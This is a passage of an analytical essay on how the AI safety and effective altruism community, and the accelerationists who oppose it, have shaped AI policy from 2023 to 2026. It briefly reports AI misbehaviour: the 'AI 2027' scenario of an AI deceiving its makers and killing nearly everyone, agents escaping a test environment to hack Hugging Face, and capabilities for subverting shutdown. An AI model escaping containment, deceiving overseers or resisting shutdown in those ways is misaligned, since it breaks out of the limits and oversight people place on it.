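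Most newcomers join these communities through career advice and web forums. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, meet like-minded people online and get advice on which job would reduce the most risk. Forecasters express beliefs about the future as numbers that others can cite, such as the chance of human-level AI by a given year. Research papers supply technical problems to work on, and often circulate on forums and preprint servers before journal review. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on the field's questions. In September 2022, for example, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offered up to $1.5 million for essays that would change its views on the risks of AI. FTX went bankrupt two months later and the fund closed.

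Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the overlapping groups have merged into one community whose moral convictions and factual claims support each other. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas enter public debate through sources that seem independent. An official who hears the same warning from a RAND analyst, a Senate fellow and a company researcher may mistake one community's view for three independent judgements.

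The study describes this community in detail but does not compare it with others. Economists also circulate unreviewed papers, hire through personal networks and award prizes, and few would conclude from this that their findings are wrong. To show that the culture distorts judgement, the researchers would need a case in which it led members to make a mistake that outsiders avoided.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, an outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes a field in which funders and the researchers they pay often share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Much of the research appears on the Alignment Forum, where members admit newcomers who have earned their trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. Researchers in natural language processing complain that safety researchers "reinvent" existing methods because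 they do not read the literature. Insiders told Transformer that such closeness saves time, and that three months of peer review is very long when new models appear so often.

Events do seem to change the community's views, though. The study *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to measure how often members discussed different kinds of risk. Their discussion shifted towards more tangible dangers after ChatGPT's release, and shifted again, by less, after GPT-4's. Most individual writers discussed the whole range of risks, so the change did not come from one faction displacing another.

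### Is effective altruism transhumanism in disguise?

Ahmed and colleagues see a merger of several traditions. In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman (2023) makes the bolder claim that the movement is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". On this view, the transhumanists of the 1990s had an image problem. The Extropians were libertarians, often hostile to government, and few academics or officials took them seriously. In 2002 James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association advised his colleagues to leave their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" behind and promise that government would make the new technologies safe and available to all.

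Gleiberman argues that transhumanists then presented their aims as charity in two ways. Some stressed the lives new technology would save. In 2002, the Singularity Institute told donors that no other small gift would do more good, because a friendly superintelligence could cure disease and end poverty. Others warned that AI might destroy humanity. Gleiberman writes that they thereby admitted the main objection to their project before anyone else could raise it, as a vaccine exposes the body to a weak form of a disease. They could then advise governments on managing technologies they still wanted to create.

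*Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper by Nick Bostrom, links the futurist goal of colonising space to concern about human extinction. Bostrom estimated that colonising the nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He argued that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, preventing extinction still matters more than speed. Those galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1% of the potential lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

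Gleiberman is right that, by this reasoning, never building the technology would also be a disaster. But Bostrom's figures imply that almost any delay that makes AI safer is worthwhile. This is very different advice from the Extropians', so the shift was more than a change of image.

The historical part of the argument is well supported. The same people appear in both movements, and Hughes's advice shows that at least one leading transhumanist planned a change of presentation. The charge that the movement disguised its aims needs more evidence. Yudkowsky publicly described giving up the hope that intelligence alone would make AI good, and MIRI still tells its supporters that it wants superintelligence eventually. Such openness would be unusual in a movement hiding its aims. Gleiberman also treats the relief of poverty as a front for the movement's real interests, yet Coefficient Giving says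 it is significantly increasing its grants for global health in 2026 as well.

Effective altruists have another answer, which the blogger Scott Alexander put forward in 2022. Concern for the far future is one reason to prevent extinction, but people who think AI might kill everybody within a few decades don't need it, because their own children would be among the dead. A senator can accept that argument without having a view on colonising galaxies. But it works only for people who think the danger is likely and near. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million this century would need the enormous numbers in Bostrom's paper to justify spending a billion dollars a year on reducing it.

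### Short texts for busy people

Advisers give officials texts to read, and the most effective have been short or easy to follow. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, circulated a plan to license the development of advanced AI. He told another group of funders that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the funders to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished. That September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Mitt Romney, a Republican, said what he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

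The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened. He acted on that fear in April 2024, when he and three other senators published a framework for overseeing models that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Congress passed no law based on it, and Romney left the Senate in January 2025.

Fear of AI also faded. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that fear alone could not justify legislation, and asked which specific harm a new law would prevent. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, the article that reported his remarks, describes a campaign by IBM, Meta and others against strict rules, which may have influenced him. But his question is a fair one for a legislator to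 ask, and in 2024 safety advocates had to rely mostly on arguments about future systems to answer it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others, and they published it in April 2025. The story describes month by month how a fictional American company might automate its own research while China tries to catch up. It has two endings, one in which officials choose to keep racing and the AI deceives its makers and eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down long enough to build systems they can control. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that people should put every plan through "scenario scrutiny", working out in detail what would happen if somebody carried it out, because many plans turn out not to work when examined this closely.

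The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 for a podcast episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Within days Douthat also interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

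Vance's statements before and after make it possible to check what the reading did:

| Date | What Vance said |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future |
| May 2025 | Had read "AI 2027"; unsure whether America could pause, because of China |
| Mid-September 2026 | Rejected calls to slow AI; called companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" |
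| End of September 2026 | Dismissed fears of an AI like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films; warned that advanced models already threaten cybersecurity |

Vance's answer in May 2025 was more open than his speech in Paris, and a safety advocate could reasonably be pleased that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable. The story's plot also encourages such an answer, since half of the drama comes from the Chinese rival. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* notes that Douthat had introduced the subject by setting existential risk aside. Most of what Vance said about AI therefore concerned its ordinary effects.

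By September 2026 Vance no longer showed this openness. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that he told Americans they "should not be scared", and IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he distinguished between killer robots and hacking. A few days later, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Trump named him to a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. The name shows how widely Bostrom's vocabulary has spread, but people who want to win a race to superintelligence also use the word. "AI 2027" certainly reached Vance, but it is doubtful that it changed his beliefs, and none of his decisions appear to follow its advice.

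### Two public letters in 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn helped found, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk. No laboratory announced a pause and no government ordered one. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. A company that has just released a model also has its own reasons to wait before starting the next.

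Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the call for a pause. A company that paused for six months would have lost its position unless the others paused too. Signing the statement didn't commit the companies to any action, and it drew attention to how powerful their products might become.

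UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the statement within two weeks, saying that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war and that "We must take those warnings seriously." Fisher and Severini point out that he presented the signatories' opinion as that of experts in general, although AI researchers disagreed sharply. Guterres also proposed ways to govern AI internationally, and in October 2023 he appointed an advisory body.

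Guterres referred to the statement himself, which is clear evidence that it reached him. The evidence that it made a difference is weaker. His report *Our Common Agenda* had already proposed a global agreement on digital technology, including AI regulation, in 2021, and the UN could not have developed a programme from nothing in thirteen days. The statement probably made existing proposals more urgent and gave him a striking way to introduce them. In the same remarks, he warned that the new technology must not distract people from the damage that digital platforms were already doing.

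The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Even if the center had spent the whole grant on its one-sentence statement about AI risk, the publicity would have been cheap by the standards of international politics.

### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

Britain changed course faster than any other government. In March 2023 its AI white paper proposed no new regulator or immediate legislation and mentioned existential risk only in passing. By November the country had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and opened a public institute to test the most advanced models.

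In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the dangers discussed. In June he put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Its advisers included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

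At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the same time. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily, and it had no power to stop a release.

The white paper records the earlier policy, which clearly changed between March and November. Safety advocates supplied the argument, some of the advisers, and the chairman's published opinions. Politico reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts on advanced AI, though it gave no figures. But GPT-4, which appeared two weeks before the white paper and too late to shape it, would have prompted a rethink even without the advocates. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology,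 and a medium-sized country could lead a summit on safety. The extinction statement cannot have started the process, since he had met the company heads a week before its publication.

Britain would probably have created some government body for AI in 2023 even if Yudkowsky had never worked on the subject. But without the safety community, it is much harder to explain why that body's main task was testing models for catastrophic dangers, rather than promoting AI or policing discrimination. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit, and both institutes survived changes of government, although they were renamed. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano is now the American center's head of safety, according to Transformer.

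Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, challenged the summit's priorities during her visit. She asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs also faces an existential threat. The question of whom AI safety protects came up again in California.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and face lawsuits if their negligence led to a disaster, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

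Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which also put safety first. Under the *Blueprint*, a safe system should work without discrimination or other harm when people use it as intended, and outsiders should be able to audit it. SB 1047 addressed rare disasters, some of which might begin when a model behaves in ways nobody intended. A hiring program that rejects women could therefore meet SB 1047's standard but fail the *Blueprint*'s, and a model could help someone make a virus even if it never contributed to discrimination.

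The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after technology companies and investors campaigned against it. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even though a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security.

Among the cases here, SB 1047 shows the most direct link between a safety organisation and the wording of a bill. It failed only narrowly, since a majority of legislators in the state where most of the leading companies are based voted for it before Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but drops the rules on shutdown and the special liability. The veto therefore limited what became law to the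 parts of the programme that were least burdensome for companies.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their official summary, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

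The bill's definition of superintelligence is wider than Bostrom's, which covers only machines that greatly exceed people. The bill covers any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Under the bill, a company that reached the human level and stopped there would therefore have broken the law, and it would have a strong interest in disputing what counts as "broad".

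Much of the content comes from the safety literature. The agency would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", which Bostrom's book had described. MIRI had called for an international halt since 2024, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. Such groups also work directly with members of Congress. Brad Sherman, for example, consulted MIRI's Nate Soares for his bill on AI "ambition".

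The sponsors themselves point first to events. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that they cited the first synthetic virus designed by AI and a series of hacks by AI agents. In the worst of these hacks, in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety researchers helped explain the incident, though they did not cause it. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate it independently.

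Sanders also had older reasons to distrust the companies. He had already called for a halt to new data centres and for a fund that would pay every American $1,000 a year from the largest AI firms' wealth. He might well have proposed strict limits on AI without reading any safety researchers. But the bill defines superintelligence, which a politician worried only about jobs and electricity bills would not need to do. The safety community therefore probably had more influence on what the bill bans than on whether Sanders opposed the industry. Gizmodo thought the bill was very unlikely to pass under the Trump administration, and it had not become law by early December.

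Sherman's 2003 clause called for officials to consider superhuman AI but set aside no money for it. The 2026 bill would have made building it punishable by prison. By then, there was also an answer to Lieu's question about the specific harm, which safety advocates had been unable to answer in 2024.

### Whose agenda was it?

Critics of the safety community think its success served the AI companies. A 2023 Politico investigation described the community's ties to those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose board included Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. People with these ties were paying for advisers in Congress while it considered whether to license AI developers.

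Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could afford to meet licence terms, so licensing would entrench the existing leaders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the *Blueprint*, feared that Congress would give AI only "one shot" and waste it on science fiction. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows might draft laws that affected their backers.

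Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and would not affect small companies. He said Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant for safety work and received no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his own investment. Horizon and Open Philanthropy also pointed to other groups that pay for congressional fellows, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

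The companies' responses to SB 1047, a real bill, are better evidence than either side's predictions. If the bill had favoured the leading companies, they should have welcomed it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic asked for changes before saying that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that he favoured licensing, but supporting a proposal with no text carries little risk. Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". A donor who wanted to enrich these companies would have had better options than funding people who proposed exposing them to lawsuits.

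The evidence also counts against the fear that catastrophe would crowd out other harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including ones on deepfakes and the labelling of AI content. In May 2025 Trump signed a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including fakes made with AI, the harm Harris had described. Congress has passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk. Biden's 2023 order covered both kinds of harm, along with civil rights and jobs.

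Stretton's objection doesn't depend on these results, because a conflict of interest is improper even if it has no effect. Disclosure would address part of the objection. But the objection may become more pressing, since the OpenAI Foundation's money depends on the value of OpenAI. Another post on the effective altruist forum, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years. If many of them made their fortunes in AI, researchers will be asking for money from people who would lose from a ban.

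### Two ways of reaching people in power

The safety community and Singularity University both told powerful people that AI would soon transform the world, but they were funded differently. Executives paid the school for a five-day program in California and could decide not to recommend it, so the school had good reason to end by emphasizing opportunities. Donors paid for the safety community's advisers, whose advice was free to the people receiving it, so the advisers could deliver an unwelcome message. They also stayed much longer, for a year or two.

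The results differ partly because legislatures publish bills, votes and sponsors, while companies rarely explain in public why they changed an investment. The school may therefore have influenced businesses in ways nobody can see. The exponential argument reached the Danish government, which published its conclusions, but the argument changed little.

| | Safety-focused communities | Exponential-technology educators |
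|---|---|---|
| Audience | Legislators and their staff, federal agencies, think tanks, the UN, AI researchers | Executives, investors and entrepreneurs, with some ministers and officials |
| Funding | Gifts, including $351 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving | Fees ($15,900 for five days in 2026), investors and sponsors, including $1.5 million a year from Google until 2017 |
| Message on alignment | The main subject, with advice that runs from testing models to banning superintelligence | At most two of 23 sample sessions |
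| Traceable results in government | Guterres's response; the focus of Britain's institute; SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the weaker SB 53; parts of a proposed federal ban | Official support for a Danish branch; no known change in AI policy |
| Clear failures | The six-month pause; Vance's position on slowing AI | No documented change in an institution's decisions about AI |

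## The accelerationist campaign against AI regulation

Opponents of AI safety rules in Washington after 2023 also drew on the futurists, specifically their call for speed. Their version of accelerationism holds that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that safety regulation does more harm than good. Its best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), appeared on 16 October 2023, two weeks before President Biden signed his order on AI. Andreessen called for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to make sure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true. Kurzweil had presented the law as a description of how technology develops. If people have to make it come true, it is a goal, and past growth does not guarantee that they will reach it.

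### What accelerationists took from earlier futurists

Andreessen ended the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints". About a third are economists, most of them admirers of free markets. The list also includes Kurzweil, Kevin Kelly, John von Neumann, John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel, and Nick Land, a British philosopher. Land described capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself forward and may leave humanity behind. Andreessen borrowed Land's "techno-capital machine" but drew the opposite conclusion, insisting that it "works for us".

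None of the people who founded the Extropy Institute, the World Transhumanist Association or the Singularity Institute is on the list. But Andreessen's main target is the Precautionary Principle, which he calls "deeply immoral" and to which the Extropy Institute had promoted its Proactionary Principle as the alternative. He disagrees with futurists such as Diamandis and Altman, who expected AI to replace most work and wanted governments to share out the proceeds. Andreessen's version of the abundance message would require much less from taxpayers, because he thinks that human wants are infinite, so work will never run out, and that a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

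The first two names on the list, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, are accounts from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and whose name mocks effective altruism. Its founders argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, so the growth of intelligence, in people or machines, is a natural process that nobody should obstruct. Even if the physics were right, that would not make the process good for people, since harmful processes such as forest fires also obey thermodynamics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, wrote as @BasedBeffJezos and named his chip company Extropic, a name very close to that of the Extropians. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a London student newspaper, credits Andreessen and Verdon with launching e/acc together. But Andreessen listed the e/acc accounts among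 people he had learned from, which suggests that he joined an existing movement.

Alexander Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces the outlook to F.M. Esfandiary, a futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to turn 100 that year. In *Upwingers* (1973), FM-2030 argued that left and right both accept the human predicament and only try to improve life within it, while "up-wingers" accept no limit as permanent. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later applied this idea to present-day politics in *The Proactionary Imperative*, where they predicted that left and right would give way to "up" (people who take risks with technology to enhance humanity) and "down" (people who favour precaution and the environment).

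Thomas, who openly identifies as down-wing, argues that up-wing thought is now highly influential in large technology companies and in the American government. Andreessen's manifesto does resemble up-wing thought. It presents techno-optimism as a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy" that is open to left and right, and claims that more technology can solve every material problem. But Andreessen also denies being a utopian, and the 56 names he lists do not include FM-2030 or Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska, who wrote *The Proactionary Imperative*. Thomas shows that the ideas are similar but not that one led to the other, and Andreessen, as an investor in technology companies, has other reasons to think that technology solves problems.

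### Three arguments for speed

Andreessen makes a moral argument that slowing AI down kills people, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He calls this "a form of murder". This is a serious argument. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million preventable deaths. But human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On these figures, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion). Anyone who thinks AI poses no danger should therefore agree with Andreessen, and the dispute is about how dangerous AI is and whether a delay would make it safer.

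Andreessen thinks the existential risk from AI is close to zero. His manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" without arguing against it. In an essay that June, however, he had argued that AI is not alive and has no wants, so the idea that it might decide to kill people is a category error. Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine pursue an aim effectively, which it can do without being alive, as OpenAI agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

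Accelerationists' economic argument is that regulation protects the companies it is meant to restrain. A $2 million safety audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but crippling for one with $10 million. Fifty different state laws would multiply such costs, which is the best reason for a single federal law. Legislators can spare small developers these costs by exempting them, as California's SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold. Accelerationists reply that thresholds tend to fall and that successful start-ups will soon cross them anyway.

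The accelerationists' last argument is that rivals will keep developing AI. Andreessen wrote that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". This is Vinge's argument from competition, with autocracies named as the rivals. It is a good argument against a country stopping alone, but it gives little reason to reject an agreement to slow down together. It also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. Andreessen simply asserts this, writing that people "will always be the masters of technology".

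### From investors to government advisers

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. David Sacks, another investor, had held a fundraiser for Trump the month before and later became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to work on AI policy at the White House. The firm also stood by the essay's ideas, and on 1 January 2026 it republished a 2023 podcast episode about the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

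The evidence suggests that the investors changed sides mostly for business reasons. An encyclopedia entry, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, cites a New York Times report that Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires moved Andreessen towards Trump. The tax would have applied to gains on unsold shares, and a venture capitalist's wealth consists largely of such gains. Andreessen said in December 2024 that meetings with Biden's officials had convinced him they meant to leave AI to a few large companies. He objected to that on ideological grounds, but he also had a business reason to object, because his firm makes its money from start-ups.

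Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The investors wanted this, but they probably did not cause it. In December 2023, seven months before Andreessen endorsed him, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order on his first day, and linked the order to the censorship of Americans' speech. Republicans complained in their July 2024 platform that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The best-documented reason for the repeal is therefore ideological, but the ideology was Republican resentment of what the party saw as liberal bias in technology companies, not belief in Kurzweil's law.

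Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris. He had once worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel had largely financed his Senate campaign. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also cautioned other countries against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian governments. The speech contains two of Andreessen's three arguments, so the role of ideas is better documented here than the role of money. Where Vance got those arguments is less clear, because many Republicans distrusted big technology companies independently of venture capitalists.

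The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025 and gave rivalry with China as the reason for it. The plan contains more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, a search for federal rules that hinder AI, and less federal AI funding for states with burdensome laws. It also supports research into how AI models work and how to control them, as well as testing for biological and cyber risks, although a strict follower of the manifesto might have left these measures out.

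Rivalry with China is hard to accept as the whole explanation. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were much better than any it could then legally export there, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sacks and Nvidia offered a coherent strategy for such sales, which was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its competitor the hardware. The decision fits better with officials who see AI as an important export industry.

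Business interest is easiest to document in the attempts to override state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed to get a similar measure into the defence bill that autumn, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the industry still needed Congress to override them.

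By then, AI investors and executives had begun spending money to make Congress friendlier to the industry. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides the states, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its largest donors as Andreessen and Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna, also at $25 million. These donors may well believe everything in the manifesto, but they would also profit if the campaign succeeded, and their donations cannot show which reason mattered more.

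### "The United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country"

Mathur reports that on 16 September 2026 an account linked to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist above the Pentagon. The caption said that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". The account was very probably @DoWCTO, which belongs to the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. @DoWCTO had already posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" by 15 September, when *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) linked to it. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published on 17 September, also includes a screenshot from @DoWCTO.

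The immediate cause was a series of calls for slower AI development, made in September by Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei after the summer's hacks by AI agents. In the same weeks Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which more than a hundred million people read within a day. Ben Goertzel replied in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruist network before joining any AI company, and that the network had orchestrated the publicity. Goertzel once directed research at the Singularity Institute, so the quarrel was partly between branches of the old futurist movement. Coxon's earlier membership makes the story of his sudden awakening less convincing, but it doesn't affect whether his warning was right.

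Trump answered the calls on 14 September, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and calling the idea a hoax. Andreessen had written in his manifesto that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff". Trump's administration had adopted the accelerationists' policy even though he rejected the forecast behind it. This is a good reason not to infer officials' beliefs about AI from their opposition to regulation.

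The posts also continued an older fight with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had attacked the company's "defective altruism" because its terms of service restricted what the military could do with Claude, and he had ordered his department to designate it a supply chain risk. A department strategy memo from January 2026 used the safety community's vocabulary but ranked its main concern second, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

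Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the campaign to fears of losing ground to China and of a slowdown bringing down a stock market that depended on AI shares. Officials gave the first reason themselves. A memo that circulated in the White House the following week suggests a third motive, winning votes. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that one of Trump's political advisers wrote the memo to present effective altruists as a cult that puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo put Amodei at the foundation of the movement, although he says he is not a member.

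The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, pointed out that donors had sent $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the line about shrimp and families, but it does not address the movement's claims about AI, which were what the administration wanted to discredit.

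The attacks do not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the campaign began. But the hacks and the resignation were in the news at the same time, so the posts may have had no effect.

### What the campaign groups spent in 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave accelerationists a chance to show that opposing them was dangerous. They copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024: build a very large fund, punish a few opponents and reward allies in both parties. Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, formed within months to counter Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to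 an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

Leading the Future launched with around $100 million, Stan reports, but federal filings show that the accelerationists spent less on candidates than their opponents. Up to 6 November, groups on their side had spent $27.9 million campaigning for or against candidates, while safety groups and populist critics of AI had spent $44.4 million, according to Gage. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a total of $79 million instead of $72.3 million, probably because the two counts include different groups. Neither figure covers nonprofits that do not have to report their donors. Some totals are larger, but most of the $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) was cryptocurrency money.

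| Contest | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's allies: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
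| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
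| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The accelerationists' one notable success was Bores's defeat in a New York primary. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him because he had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. A primary is also a better test of the effect of campaign money than a general election, because all the candidates belong to the same party. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much on the race as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so other legislators had little reason to conclude that the subject was politically dangerous.

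After the primaries, Leading the Future grew cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were bound to win. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White points out that backing certain winners earns goodwill and makes a group's success rate look impressive, but it cannot change who sits in Congress.

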